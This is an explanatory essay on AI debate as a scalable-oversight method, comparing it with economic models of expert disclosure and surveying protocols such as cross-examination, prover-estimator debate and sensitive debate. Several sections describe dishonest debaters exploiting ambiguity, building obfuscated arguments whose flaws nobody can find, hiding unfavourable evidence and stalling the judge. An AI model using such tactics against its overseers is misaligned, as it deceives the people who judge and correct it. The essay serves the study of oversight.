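An expert deciding whether to show good evidence at a cost is in Anne's position. Showing it can be worth the cost only if the judge's estimate after silence is lower than the expert's own. The expert expects a second expert to close part of this gap at no cost to the first. This holds whichever side the second expert is on, so the effect is not just allies leaving the work to each other. The more the second expert reveals, the less the first gains by revealing anything.

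Without a cost, an expert who is only just willing to show its evidence agrees with the estimate the judge would form after silence. It therefore doesn't expect the other expert's evidence to move that estimate up or down on average. Each expert then reveals exactly what it would reveal alone, so a second expert always helps the judge.

When disclosure is costly, a judge may do better to refuse to hear one side. Emons and Fluet (2019) found this in *Strategic communication with reporting costs*, using a model where both parties have the same information. The refusal puts the burden of proof on the other side, but the judge has to announce it beforehand and keep to it.

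### When it costs something to hide evidence

Hiding evidence can also be costly. Kartik and colleagues cite Honda, which the US road safety regulator fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. When hiding evidence costs more than showing it, the effect of a second expert reverses.

Suppose the expert arguing for yes has evidence that yes has only a 30% chance of being correct. If the expert says nothing, the judge will estimate 40%, but hiding evidence carries an expected penalty of 0.1. An expert reporting alone gets 0.3 either way, so it is indifferent. Now suppose a second expert will also report. The first expert knows that 40% is too high and expects the second expert's report to bring it down, say to 36% on average. Hiding the evidence now yields only 0.26, less than the 0.3 from showing it, so the first expert shows it.

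Each expert's openness therefore encourages the other's. In this case, a second expert always helps the judge, both by revealing evidence and by leading the first expert to reveal more. The important figure is the net cost, which is the cost of showing evidence minus the expected penalty for hiding it.

Lying can also be costly. In *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023), two fully informed experts with opposing interests can misreport, but bigger lies cost them more. In the equilibria Vaccari considers plausible, the judge learns only part of what the experts know.

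### Why rivals may search less

*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) shows that adding an expert can reduce how much each expert invests in finding evidence, even if the experts are on opposite sides.

Suppose again that yes and no are equally likely, and that a search finds proof of the right answer 60% of the time. An expert who wants the judge to believe yes will show proof of yes and hide proof of no. If the judge expects this expert to search and hears nothing, the judge's estimate of the probability of yes falls to 29%. The expert has a 30% chance of finding proof of yes, which would raise that estimate from 29% to 100%, so the search is worth 0.3 × 0.71, or about 0.21, to the expert.

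If the opponent is also searching and neither expert presents evidence, the judge's estimate stays at 50%. Proof of yes then raises the estimate only from 50% to 100%, so the search is worth 0.15 to the expert. If searching costs 0.18, the expert would search if it were the only one, but not against an active opponent. In one equilibrium, only one of them searches, and the judge learns no more than from a single expert. In Kartik and colleagues' model, where experts choose how much to invest, the judge can learn less from several experts than from one.

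Dewatripont and Tirole find instead that competition produces more evidence, because in their model the employer sets the advocates' pay in advance, high enough to make both searches worthwhile. In the 2017 model, the experts care only about what the judge believes, and the judge cannot offer them anything more. If both experts in the example had 25% more at stake, a search would be worth 0.19 even against an active opponent, and both would search.

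AI developers are closer to Dewatripont and Tirole's employer, because they decide how much reward a win brings. They can make searching for evidence worthwhile by raising that reward relative to any penalty for using computation, provided the debaters' goal is to earn it.

### What these costs might be in an AI debate

The papers on costly disclosure discuss lawsuits, companies and regulators, so applying them to AI debate requires interpretation. The clearest counterpart to a disclosure cost is a charge for each word or unit of computation that a debater uses to present evidence. A developer might add this charge to save money or the judge's time. If the debater is also charged for its own research, that charge is a search cost, as in the 2017 model.

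A limit on transcript length is a looser match for the cost of presenting evidence, because adding evidence has no downside until the debater runs out of room. After that, each new piece displaces another. A limit may still be better than no limit, since without one, Kenton and colleagues' critic won by sheer length. The risk is that debaters will leave out suggestive evidence and wait for the other side to correct any false impression.

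A penalty for omissions found later would be a concealment cost. AI developers may find it easier to impose than courts do, because they can record which documents a debater opened and which tests it ran. If presenting a piece of evidence costs a debater 5% of the value of a win, and an audit catches one omission in ten, the penalty would have to exceed half the value of a win for hiding the evidence to cost more on average than presenting it. The audit would also have to distinguish evidence the debater hid from evidence it never found.

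Penalizing experts for omitting evidence could discourage them from searching for it. In the last example, suppose the expert had to reveal whatever it found. A search would be just as likely to lower the judge's estimate from 50% to zero as to raise it to 100%, so the expert would gain nothing on average. A developer who punishes omissions may therefore need to reward searching, or at least check that the debaters are still doing it.

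How well Kartik and colleagues' results apply to AI debate also depends on how the judge's beliefs determine the debaters' rewards. Kartik and colleagues assume that an expert's payoff rises in proportion to the judge's belief. Kenton and colleagues' debaters were rewarded similarly, since each received a share of the judge's votes. If the judge instead declares the likelier answer the winner, a debater gains nothing by raising the judge's belief in its answer from 60% to 90%. Kartik and colleagues found that with other kinds of payoff, the effect of an opponent can be unclear or even reversed.

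They also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, which is doubtful for two copies of one model that have read the same documents. They also examine the opposite extreme, in which any two experts who find evidence find exactly the same thing. Two opposed experts then each reveal less than they would alone, even if showing evidence is free. When the yes expert is silent, the judge has to consider that the no expert may be hiding evidence for yes. Silence therefore hurts the yes expert less, so it has less reason to show evidence that is only mildly favourable. Depending on what is at stake in the decision, some judges would do better with either expert alone than with both.

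## Cross-examination that narrows a dispute to one checkable step

Judges in the economic models may lack facts or time, but they understand every argument they hear. An overseer of a capable AI system often won't understand the system's arguments in full. For example, a research project can rest on thousands of small steps that are each easy enough to assess but together are too long for anyone to follow. Debate theorists design their rules for a judge who can check one step but not the whole argument, and they rely on the debaters to find the step that matters.

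### Descending a tree of claims

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 20. The answer is eight, but Alice says nine. The judge can add and can tell whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check all 20. In each round, Alice divides the disputed range in two and splits her count between the parts, and Bob picks the part he disputes.

| Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
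|---|---|---|
| 9 primes from 1 to 20 | 5 from 1 to 10, 4 from 11 to 20 | 1 to 10 |
| 5 primes from 1 to 10 | 3 from 1 to 5, 2 from 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| 2 primes from 6 to 10 | 1 from 6 to 8, 1 from 9 to 10 | 9 to 10 |
| 1 prime from 9 to 10 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, so Alice loses after the judge has checked four sums and one number. Because Alice's total is false, at least one half of every split must be false too, so she can move the error but not remove it. If she had said eight and split her count honestly, Bob would have found nothing false to dispute. Irving and colleagues use this procedure to count primes in ranges far too large to search. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a billion numbers take about 30 rounds.

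Their main theorem shows which questions such debates can settle in principle. It replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Suppose the question is whether Black can force a win from some position in Go, with a limit on the number of moves. The judge cannot search every possible game, but Alice, who says that Black can win, can play Black against Bob while the judge applies the rules and counts the score. If both play perfectly, Alice wins if her claim is true and loses if it is false.

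The theorem shows that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge could only check a written proof from one AI system, it could settle only the problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class.

The theorem assumes optimal play, which may take unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that debaters may never find a winning strategy even if one exists, because they have to learn from verdicts what the judge accepts. They construct problems that opposed debaters cannot learn, but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that the judge's errors can multiply the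 debaters' mistakes. In some problems, debaters with a perfect judge need to make only d mistakes, but with k wrong verdicts they make a number proportional to d × k. If d is 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could lead to something like a thousand mistakes.

### How cross-examination entered the rules

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as the debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about puzzles from a physics book, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates were unreliable even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore awkward questions, pretend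 not to understand them, or change the subject by asking new ones.

The team therefore wrote rules that narrow the dispute. Each debater supports its position with two to four short claims, and the opponent objects to any it thinks are wrong. The next round is only about one contested objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water in the tub spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. Displacement increases only if it means the ice alone, but an increase would make the water spill only if it means the ice and air together. When challenged on either step, the debater could switch to the meaning that made that step true.

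The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which step the questioner will attack. If it says it meant only the ice, the honest debater attacks the inference that the water spills. If it says it meant the air as well, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can quote the contradiction to the judge.

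An AI opponent is easy to copy because a developer can run the model again without the later messages. The OpenAI team had to approximate this with human debaters, for instance by replaying the debate from an earlier round when a debater's answer seemed to have changed. Economists also separate experts to compare their accounts, but here both accounts come from the same debater.

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP includes problems whose only known proofs are exponentially long, provided a computer could check them step by step. Such a proof can be too long for the judge to read, but with cross-examination a debater can ask for any one detail and hold its opponent to the answer, so the transcript doesn't have to include every detail.

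### Flaws that nobody can find

These theorems still assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that the guarantee fails when computing power is limited.

Suppose Alice claims that a particular 2,048-bit number is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, so both debaters know the claim is false. Alice divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range. But if he could always tell which, he would end up with a factor, and no publicly known method can find one in a feasible time on an ordinary computer. If he guesses, he will almost certainly finish at a number that isn't a factor, and Alice will win.

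This is an obfuscated argument, a false, many-step argument whose flaw neither debater can efficiently find. Alice can produce it with almost no effort and without knowing where the flaw is. In cases like this, it is easier to lie than to refute a lie, which is the reverse of what debate depends on.

The judge cannot simply distrust such arguments, because honest ones can look the same. Suppose a correct argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and another argument of the same length contains one mistake. In both debates, the opponent says there is a mistake but cannot locate it. A randomly chosen step will always pass a check in the correct argument, and will pass 99.9% of the time in the flawed one. To have a 90% chance of finding the mistake, the judge would have to check 900 steps, which is little less work than checking the whole argument without a debate.

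Barnes and Christiano did not expect the factoring example to defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in a proof about primes are much easier to find than factors. They were more worried that they seemed able to build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, the liar starts with the answer it has to defend and picks a related claim that would support the answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The liar then defends that claim in the same way, repeating the process many times. Eventually the liar is either defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to make the wrong answer look well supported.

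A debater who knows the right answer may still be unable to find the flaw in an opposing argument. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate in which Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was fairly sure that without friction both jets must travel equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could not find the mistake in an argument from Bernoulli's principle that one jet goes farther.

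An AI system could often be in this position. It may know an answer through concepts that the judge lacks, and an argument that people can judge without those concepts can be far longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this longer argument may be too long for the system to write out, even when its own argument is short. The debaters can then explore only part of the longer argument, which gives a dishonest debater the chance to obfuscate.

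### Writing out every step

The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by replacing the partial search with a complete written argument. One debater, Alice, writes the argument in steps that a person could judge. The other, Bob, names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol assumes that both debaters can predict how people would judge each step, so Bob can go through the argument and find any mistake himself.

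The method is "doubly efficient" because both the debaters and the judge can work with limited computing power. If the computation takes T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with T.

The judge may have to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) also call this way of checking a single disputed step cross-examination, and apply it to computations built from simple logical operations on two yes-or-no values. If Alice writes out a million of these operations, Bob needs 20 bits to identify the one he disputes. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, for the operation's two inputs and the result Alice claimed. They also prove that for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the judge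 needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. This second study puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so it measures the judge's effort and doesn't address obfuscation.

People often disagree about whether a step is sound, and one version of the 2023 protocol allows for this. Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice reviews the published trials and leaves out those with clear methodological flaws. For one trial, she predicts that three quarters of people would agree it is flawed. If Bob disputes her prediction, the judge asks human raters whether the trial is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to what she predicted.

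This version works well only if small errors in such predictions have little effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this effect with a number K. If every prediction is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can change by at most about K points. The number of human answers needed grows with the square of K, however long the argument is. Even when K is 1, the published protocol needs millions of answers, because it tests Alice's prediction to within a sixth of a percentage point.

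The bigger limitation is having to write everything out. An AI system that had written a large program would have to explain how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. With a tree of claims, it would have to explain only the part that the other debater disputes.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate keeps the tree but doesn't ask Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe it as follows.

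1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim, until it reaches one that a person can judge.

In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his previous probability in the direction she named, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, the human's judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities. Bob's rewards are the opposite of Alice's.

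Suppose Alice's claim is true only if all four of its subclaims are true. One of them is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the main claim is false and gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true, which is consistent if he thinks exactly one is false. Alice picks one subclaim and splits it into four in the same way, and so on. After five splits, the debate could have ended at any of 1,024 subclaims, and Bob gives the one it reached a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true.

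Alice's natural move is to say that Bob's probability is too low. If the last claim is true, as it nearly always is, she gains 1/1,024. If it is the false one, she loses 1,023/1,024. On average, these gains and losses cancel exactly. Under the older rules, Bob would almost always have lost this debate because he couldn't find the flaw. Now Alice would have to find an error in his probabilities, and she knows no more than he does.

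*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that Bob can always find probabilities that leave a dishonest Alice with almost no profit, on average across questions. Bob needs at most a multiple of Alice's computation to do this, but the multiple rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each split. One factor in the bound is about 16,000 for four subclaims and more than ten billion for ten.

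Suppose an honest Alice makes a true claim that depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true. A dishonest Bob can deny her claim by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and giving each a 99% chance of being true. Each of his estimates is then off by only one percentage point. An honest Bob would give the same estimates for an obfuscated argument, so the protocol cannot accept Alice's honest argument and reject the obfuscated one.

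It rejects both, and guarantees a win for honest provers only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. If both conditions hold, she can outlast a lying Bob because the rewards grow each round. At some point Bob's estimates, or the human judge, must agree with the truth, and Alice then gains more than she has lost. If an argument is unstable, the protocol still gives Alice no reason to lie, but a true answer may lose.

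How much this matters depends on how many true answers have stable arguments. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes argued that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020 and pointed out that it excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a stable argument exists if enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but leave open how often such evidence can be found. Irving added that Bob has to know what Alice knows.

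The first version of the proof also contained an error, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected. That version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, when it should have used each subclaim's overall probability.

### Random checks on sturdy arguments

In the paper by Li and colleagues on sensitive debate, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either pick a subclaim at random for the next round or show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses at once.

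Suppose everyone agrees that a statistical assumption is justified if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. There are 60 papers, and Alice says that 40 of them are sound and support the assumption. If the assumption is not justified, at most 30 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 10 of her 40. Bob doesn't have to work out which ones, because if he picks one of the 40 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. Ten independent picks would catch her at least 94% of the time.

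Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 of them support the assumption. A single mistake would overturn her majority, and one random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob can object that the claim is too sensitive to a single mistake, and Alice then loses even if she counted correctly. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, because we should doubt a conclusion anyway if it depends on 50 fallible judgments all being right.

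They measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which Bob calculates by giving each subclaim a weight. He makes the total weight as small as he can while ensuring that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a weight of at least 1. That smallest total is ρ. In the first example, he gives each of the 40 papers a weight of 1/10, so that any 10 of them add up to 1, and ρ is 4. In the second, one error is enough, so each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. Bob then picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, he hits an error with probability at least 1/ρ.

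If the debaters have to break down the chosen paper in turn, the chances of catching a false claim at each layer multiply. With d layers, one run of the debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. Repeating the debate a number of times proportional to ρ^d log n, where n is the length of the question, makes a false claim very unlikely to survive. An exhaustive search would have to examine q^d claims at the bottom of the tree, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With three layers, 99 subclaims per split and a ρ of 4, that is 970,299 claims, while about 190 random runs would catch a false claim at least 95% of the time.

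Even one run gives Alice some reason to be honest. An honest Alice always wins if the judge makes no mistakes, while a lying Alice may win as often as 63 times in 64. In training, however, errors by the judge or the debaters could easily obscure a difference of less than two percentage points.

The method saves no time when every step must be right, because ρ then equals q. In the count of primes, for example, each total is correct only if both halves are, so ρ and q are both 2, and random checks would take about as long as looking at every number. Bob can win that debate quickly only if he can work out which half is wrong.

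Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if human judgment is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what people would say is to ask them. This holds even if the judge can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob as an ally. If they ask too few questions, some other possible set of human judgments always reverses the conclusion while differing only on questions they are unlikely to ask. In the example with three layers, if ρ is at least 4 at every split, they would need at least 52 judgments to be right 90% of the time. In general, the number of judgments must grow in proportion to ρ^d, which matches the number the protocol uses apart from the factor of log n.

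To do better, a designer would need to know more about human judgment than how people answer particular questions, or make more use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. For mathematical problems, much stronger methods examine the instructions a computation follows. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could apply these methods to people, because that would mean reading the code that implements human judgment.

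### Whether a second debater is needed

In this last protocol, Bob does a calculation and picks at random, much like an auditor who samples invoices. He doesn't try to persuade anyone or search for mistakes, which raises the question of whether the judge needs him.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that in some cases the judge can question a single AI system instead of holding a debate between two. Debate theorists introduced the second system partly because the strongest known methods for questioning one system do not work when human judgment is a black box. Earlier work had proved that no method can work for every computation in that setting. If the conclusion depends on every one of many unpredictable judgments, a judge with only one system to question has to check them all.

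Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human judgments are wrong. The judge can question one AI system and spot-check its claims about what people would say. In one version, which is secure against a system with realistic limits on its computing power, the number of checks is proportional to 1/ε. If errors in any 5% of the judgments would leave the result unchanged, the judge would need a fixed multiple of 20 checks, whether the computation used a thousand judgments or a million.

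This kind of robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. Neither method replaces the other, because Chen and colleagues require a full description of the computation at the start, while Li and colleagues let Alice break down her claims as the debate proceeds. But the overlap weakens the case for adversarial debate. If an argument is robust enough for random checks to expose a lie, much of the protection comes from that robustness. An opponent who wants to win adds most when the argument is fragile and the opponent can find the flaw.

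### Rebuttal with and without a check

In the cheap-talk game with one rebuttal, the experts' preferences make the rebuttal informative, and the minister never checks the claim. If the engineer and the official were debaters who cared only about winning, the official would have to break the engineer's estimate into parts, find the wrong one, such as the price of concrete, and point the minister to the supplier's invoice. The minister would only have to read the invoice correctly.

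The two kinds of rebuttal therefore fail under different conditions. The economists' version can work even when there is no invoice, but it fails if the experts' combined bias is too large. The debaters' version can work even when the opponents don't care at all about the right budget. It fails if the official knows that the estimate is too high but cannot find the wrong entry, or if the dispute ends at a forecast of future floods that the minister cannot check.

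## How the judge reasons

A minister needs much less skill to settle a dispute by reading an invoice than to work out from the treasury official's bias which of his corrections to believe. Economists usually assume a judge who can reason about bias in this way, while AI debate researchers usually assume a less sophisticated one. The two fields use four kinds of judge, who would react differently to a seller who shows no certificate for a pump that may last 2, 6 or 10 years.

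| Judge | Conclusion when the seller shows nothing | Where this judge appears |
|---|---|---|
| Draws Bayesian inferences from what each side says and leaves out | The pump lasts 2 years, because a seller with a better one would have proved it | Most economic models of advice, including those of Krishna and Morgan, Milgrom, and Kartik and colleagues |
| Takes evidence at face value | The pump lasts 6 years, the average | Kovařík and Carey's and Sornwanee's models of debate; some models of juries |
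| Has a mistaken prior or makes systematic errors | The pump lasts 9 years, because the judge has always overrated this maker | Some models of juries; UK AISI's work on human error in debate |
| Reasons correctly but can do little computation | None yet, because the test log is too long to read; the judge needs someone to point to the line that matters | The complexity theory of debate |

A real overseer may resemble several of these at once.

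### When opposed interests can replace scepticism

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties' claims are verifiable, and the value of competition depends on the judge.

A sophisticated and well-informed judge may not need competing experts. The town that assumed the worst of a silent seller learned the truth from that seller alone. But it had to know that pumps vary and that sellers have certificates and want a high price. An overseer of advanced AI will often lack such knowledge. An overseer who doesn't know which tests a competent researcher would have run won't be suspicious when one is missing.

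Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed judge. Suppose a river town may need a flood wall on the north bank, on the south bank or on neither. One contractor builds only on the north bank and another only on the south, and both have a survey that proves which bank, if any, is at risk. If neither contractor shows it, the town builds a small wall on each bank as a precaution.

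When the north bank is at risk, the northern contractor shows the survey to win the contract for a large wall. The southern contractor does the same when the south bank is at risk. But when neither bank is at risk, the two rivals both want the town to build anyway, so neither shows the survey, and the town pays for two useless walls.

Competition protects even a naive judge if, for every wrong decision the judge might make in any state, at least one party prefers the right decision and can prove the facts that support it. The town can meet this condition by giving the survey to a treasury official who dislikes all spending. He will show it whenever neither bank is at risk, and the contractors will show it in the other two cases. The town doesn't need to know anyone's motives or how likely a flood is.

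Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also make up for a judge's lack of sophistication when the judge wants to advance the parties' own welfare. If the judge wants the highest total payoff for the parties, any wrong decision lowers that total, so at least one party is worse off and has a reason to speak up.

In other settings, the judge needs both competition and scepticism. Without the treasury official, the town could refuse to build unless someone shows it the survey. Each contractor would then show it when their own bank was at risk, and if neither did, the town would rightly build nothing. If the northern contractor were the only adviser, scepticism wouldn't be enough, because that contractor has no reason to reveal that the south bank is at risk.

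The condition holds automatically when there are two possible decisions and two experts who always want opposite ones. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* shows that whichever expert wants the decision that is best for the judge can prove the state and force that decision. Adding the second expert therefore never hurts the judge, though it can lower everyone's combined welfare if the first expert would have gained more from the wrong decision than the others lost.

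AI debate also meets the condition if a debater can prove the truth to the judge. When the judge could check nothing, there was a possible equilibrium in which both debaters lied. That equilibrium disappears here, because a debater who switched to the truth and proved it would always win. The contractors' shared silence would also end, because a debater could win by answering that no wall is needed.

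Market competition may not protect naive buyers. *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2016) studies buyers who don't treat a firm's silence about quality as bad news. Firms can exploit these buyers when some products are better than others, high quality is likely and many buyers are sophisticated. Campaigns to educate buyers can encourage exploitation, so training some judges to be sceptical would not necessarily protect the rest.

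### Taking selected evidence at face value

Kovařík and Carey study debates between opposed debaters before a judge who lacks this scepticism. They define a debate's error as the distance between the answer the judge adopts and the true one. A debate passes their strict test for promoting truth if the error is zero in every equilibrium. A looser test requires the error to be at most ε in every equilibrium and every possible state of the world, and another averages the error over states.

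In feature debate, a simplified model of debate, the world is a long list of features and the question is about some function of them.

1. Both debaters see every feature, and each answers the question with a number between 0 and 1.
2. They take turns revealing features, N each. They have no reason to lie, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge can check one feature.
3. The judge calculates the expected answer given the revealed features.
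4. Each debater gains from being close to the judge's estimate and from the opponent being far from it.

The judge knows how likely each possible world is, but ignores the fact that the debaters chose which features to reveal.

The judge reaches the correct answer if it depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on N + 1 features, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

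Suppose the question is whether all ten supports of a bridge are sound. Each is equally likely to be sound or cracked, and in fact all ten are sound. If each debater has four turns, the one arguing for "yes" can show the judge four sound supports. The other has no cracked support to show, so it talks about something irrelevant, such as the paint. The judge thinks the remaining six supports have a 1 in 64 chance of all being sound, so both debaters do best by answering that the bridge is almost certainly unsafe.

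A judge who considered the debaters' motives would reach the right answer after each had taken one turn. The debater arguing for "no" would have shown a cracked support if there were one, so if that debater talks about paint instead, the judge can infer that no support is cracked. Another remedy is to let a debater claim that all ten supports are sound and challenge the opponent to name an exception. Kovařík and Carey's model doesn't allow such broad claims, but they suggest adding them so that the judge could hold debaters to their earlier statements.

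Questions about whether an odd number of switches are on are also difficult. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge stays at 50% until it has seen every switch, so both debaters answer 50%, which is never right. If switches are rarely on but all of these happen to be on, the judge becomes confident after each reveal and then changes its mind at the next.

A debater can also stall. Bob might reveal that an agent altered its data after collecting them, which looks damning, and Alice would have to use a turn to show that the change corrected a typing error. If each such problem takes several facts to explain away, the judge may run out of patience before Alice has answered them all.

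Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence about the answer. Both debaters then show their strongest facts, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. The judge can still be wrong if the debate is too short. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first, five facts each double the odds of yes, and one fact divides them by eight. The full evidence makes yes 80% likely, but after two turns each the judge puts it at only 33%. Reaching 80% takes five turns each, because many modest facts take more turns to present than one strong fact.

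Short debates can also be accurate if a few features matter much more than the rest. In one version, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature has at most half as much influence as the one before. If L is the most the answer can vary between worlds, the error after each debater has taken N turns is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. With 25 turns each, the error is at most L/32.

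A designer usually won't know which kind of question the debaters are arguing about. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If the debaters' rewards change a lot, the debate is probably far from promoting truth.

### Mistaken beliefs and blind spots

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, found that a jury that starts out biased and takes evidence at face value can still reach the decision it would make with full information. In their model, each side pays to produce statistical evidence and presents only some of it. The result holds as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

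The cost of finding evidence can correct the jury's mistakes. Suppose 75% of a supplier's pumps are faulty, and a jury will award a buyer a share of £32,000 equal to its estimate of that percentage. The jury bases its estimate on a count of the pumps it is shown. The buyer shows it only faulty pumps, and the supplier shows only sound ones. Testing a pump costs £100, so finding a faulty one costs the buyer £133 on average, and finding a sound one costs the supplier £400. In equilibrium the buyer shows 45 pumps and the supplier 15, because finding another would cost either side at least as much as it would change the award. The jury therefore sees 45 faulty pumps out of 60 and correctly estimates 75%.

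Now suppose the jury favours the supplier, as if it had already seen ten sound pumps. The supplier saves money by showing only five, and the jury's estimate is still 75%. If the jury starts as if it had seen twenty, the supplier shows none. The buyer shows about 49, and the estimate falls to 71%.

The correction works because producing evidence takes resources, and supporting the truth takes fewer of them. If producing evidence took no resources, each side could show as much as the jury had time to see, and the jury would learn nothing from counting it.

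Choosing between two complete accounts can be worse than counting. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that picks one party's interpretation of the evidence but can't perfectly tell which is likelier. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings a larger gain if it wins. In equilibrium, the court's decisions favour the party with the less likely and more extreme account. This bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing the accounts or sees more evidence. AI debate removes one cause of the problem, because a debater rewarded only for winning gains nothing more from winning with an extreme answer.

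A mistaken prior is easier to correct than a mistaken way of reading evidence. Kartik and colleagues' theorem implies that if a debater starts with a more accurate belief than the judge, and both interpret evidence in the same way, the debater can expect further evidence to move the judge towards that belief on average. The correction may be too small to change the verdict. In the example with five facts for yes and one against, a judge who initially gave yes a 10% chance instead of 50% would end at 31% and still answer no. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people for their answers before and after a debate and found that they sometimes revised mistaken beliefs.

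If the judge misreads a certain kind of evidence, showing the judge more of it may only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Such errors can also be mostly of one type. In 14 of the 20 settings reviewed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of AI judges' errors consisted of accepting a wrong answer.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from UK AISI, considers how to design a protocol around human errors when nobody knows where they are. Suppose people are wrong about at most 1% of questions. The protocol lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, overrule the human answers to any 1% of questions. If Bob and Alice have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument would survive errors in any 1% of the answers.

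It is hard to decide what the 1% should be a percentage of. A judge may be wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters may ask very different ones. If half of their disputes end at questions from that 1%, the judge will get half of the disputes wrong. The proposal can also make the truth too hard to defend. As a commenter pointed out, the questions relevant to one dispute may make up far less than 1% of all questions, in which case Bob could overrule every answer Alice needs.

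Another option is to use several judges. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) argues that juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can amplify biases they share. If three jurors are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time. But if the debaters find a question that misleads each juror 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time, and adding jurors raises that error rate.

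### A judge short of time

Complexity theorists assume a judge who makes no such errors but has little computing power. This judge doesn't need to know the debaters' motives or interpret their silences. Interpreting a silence could take far more computing power than it has, because it would have to work out what each side could have shown in every possible situation.

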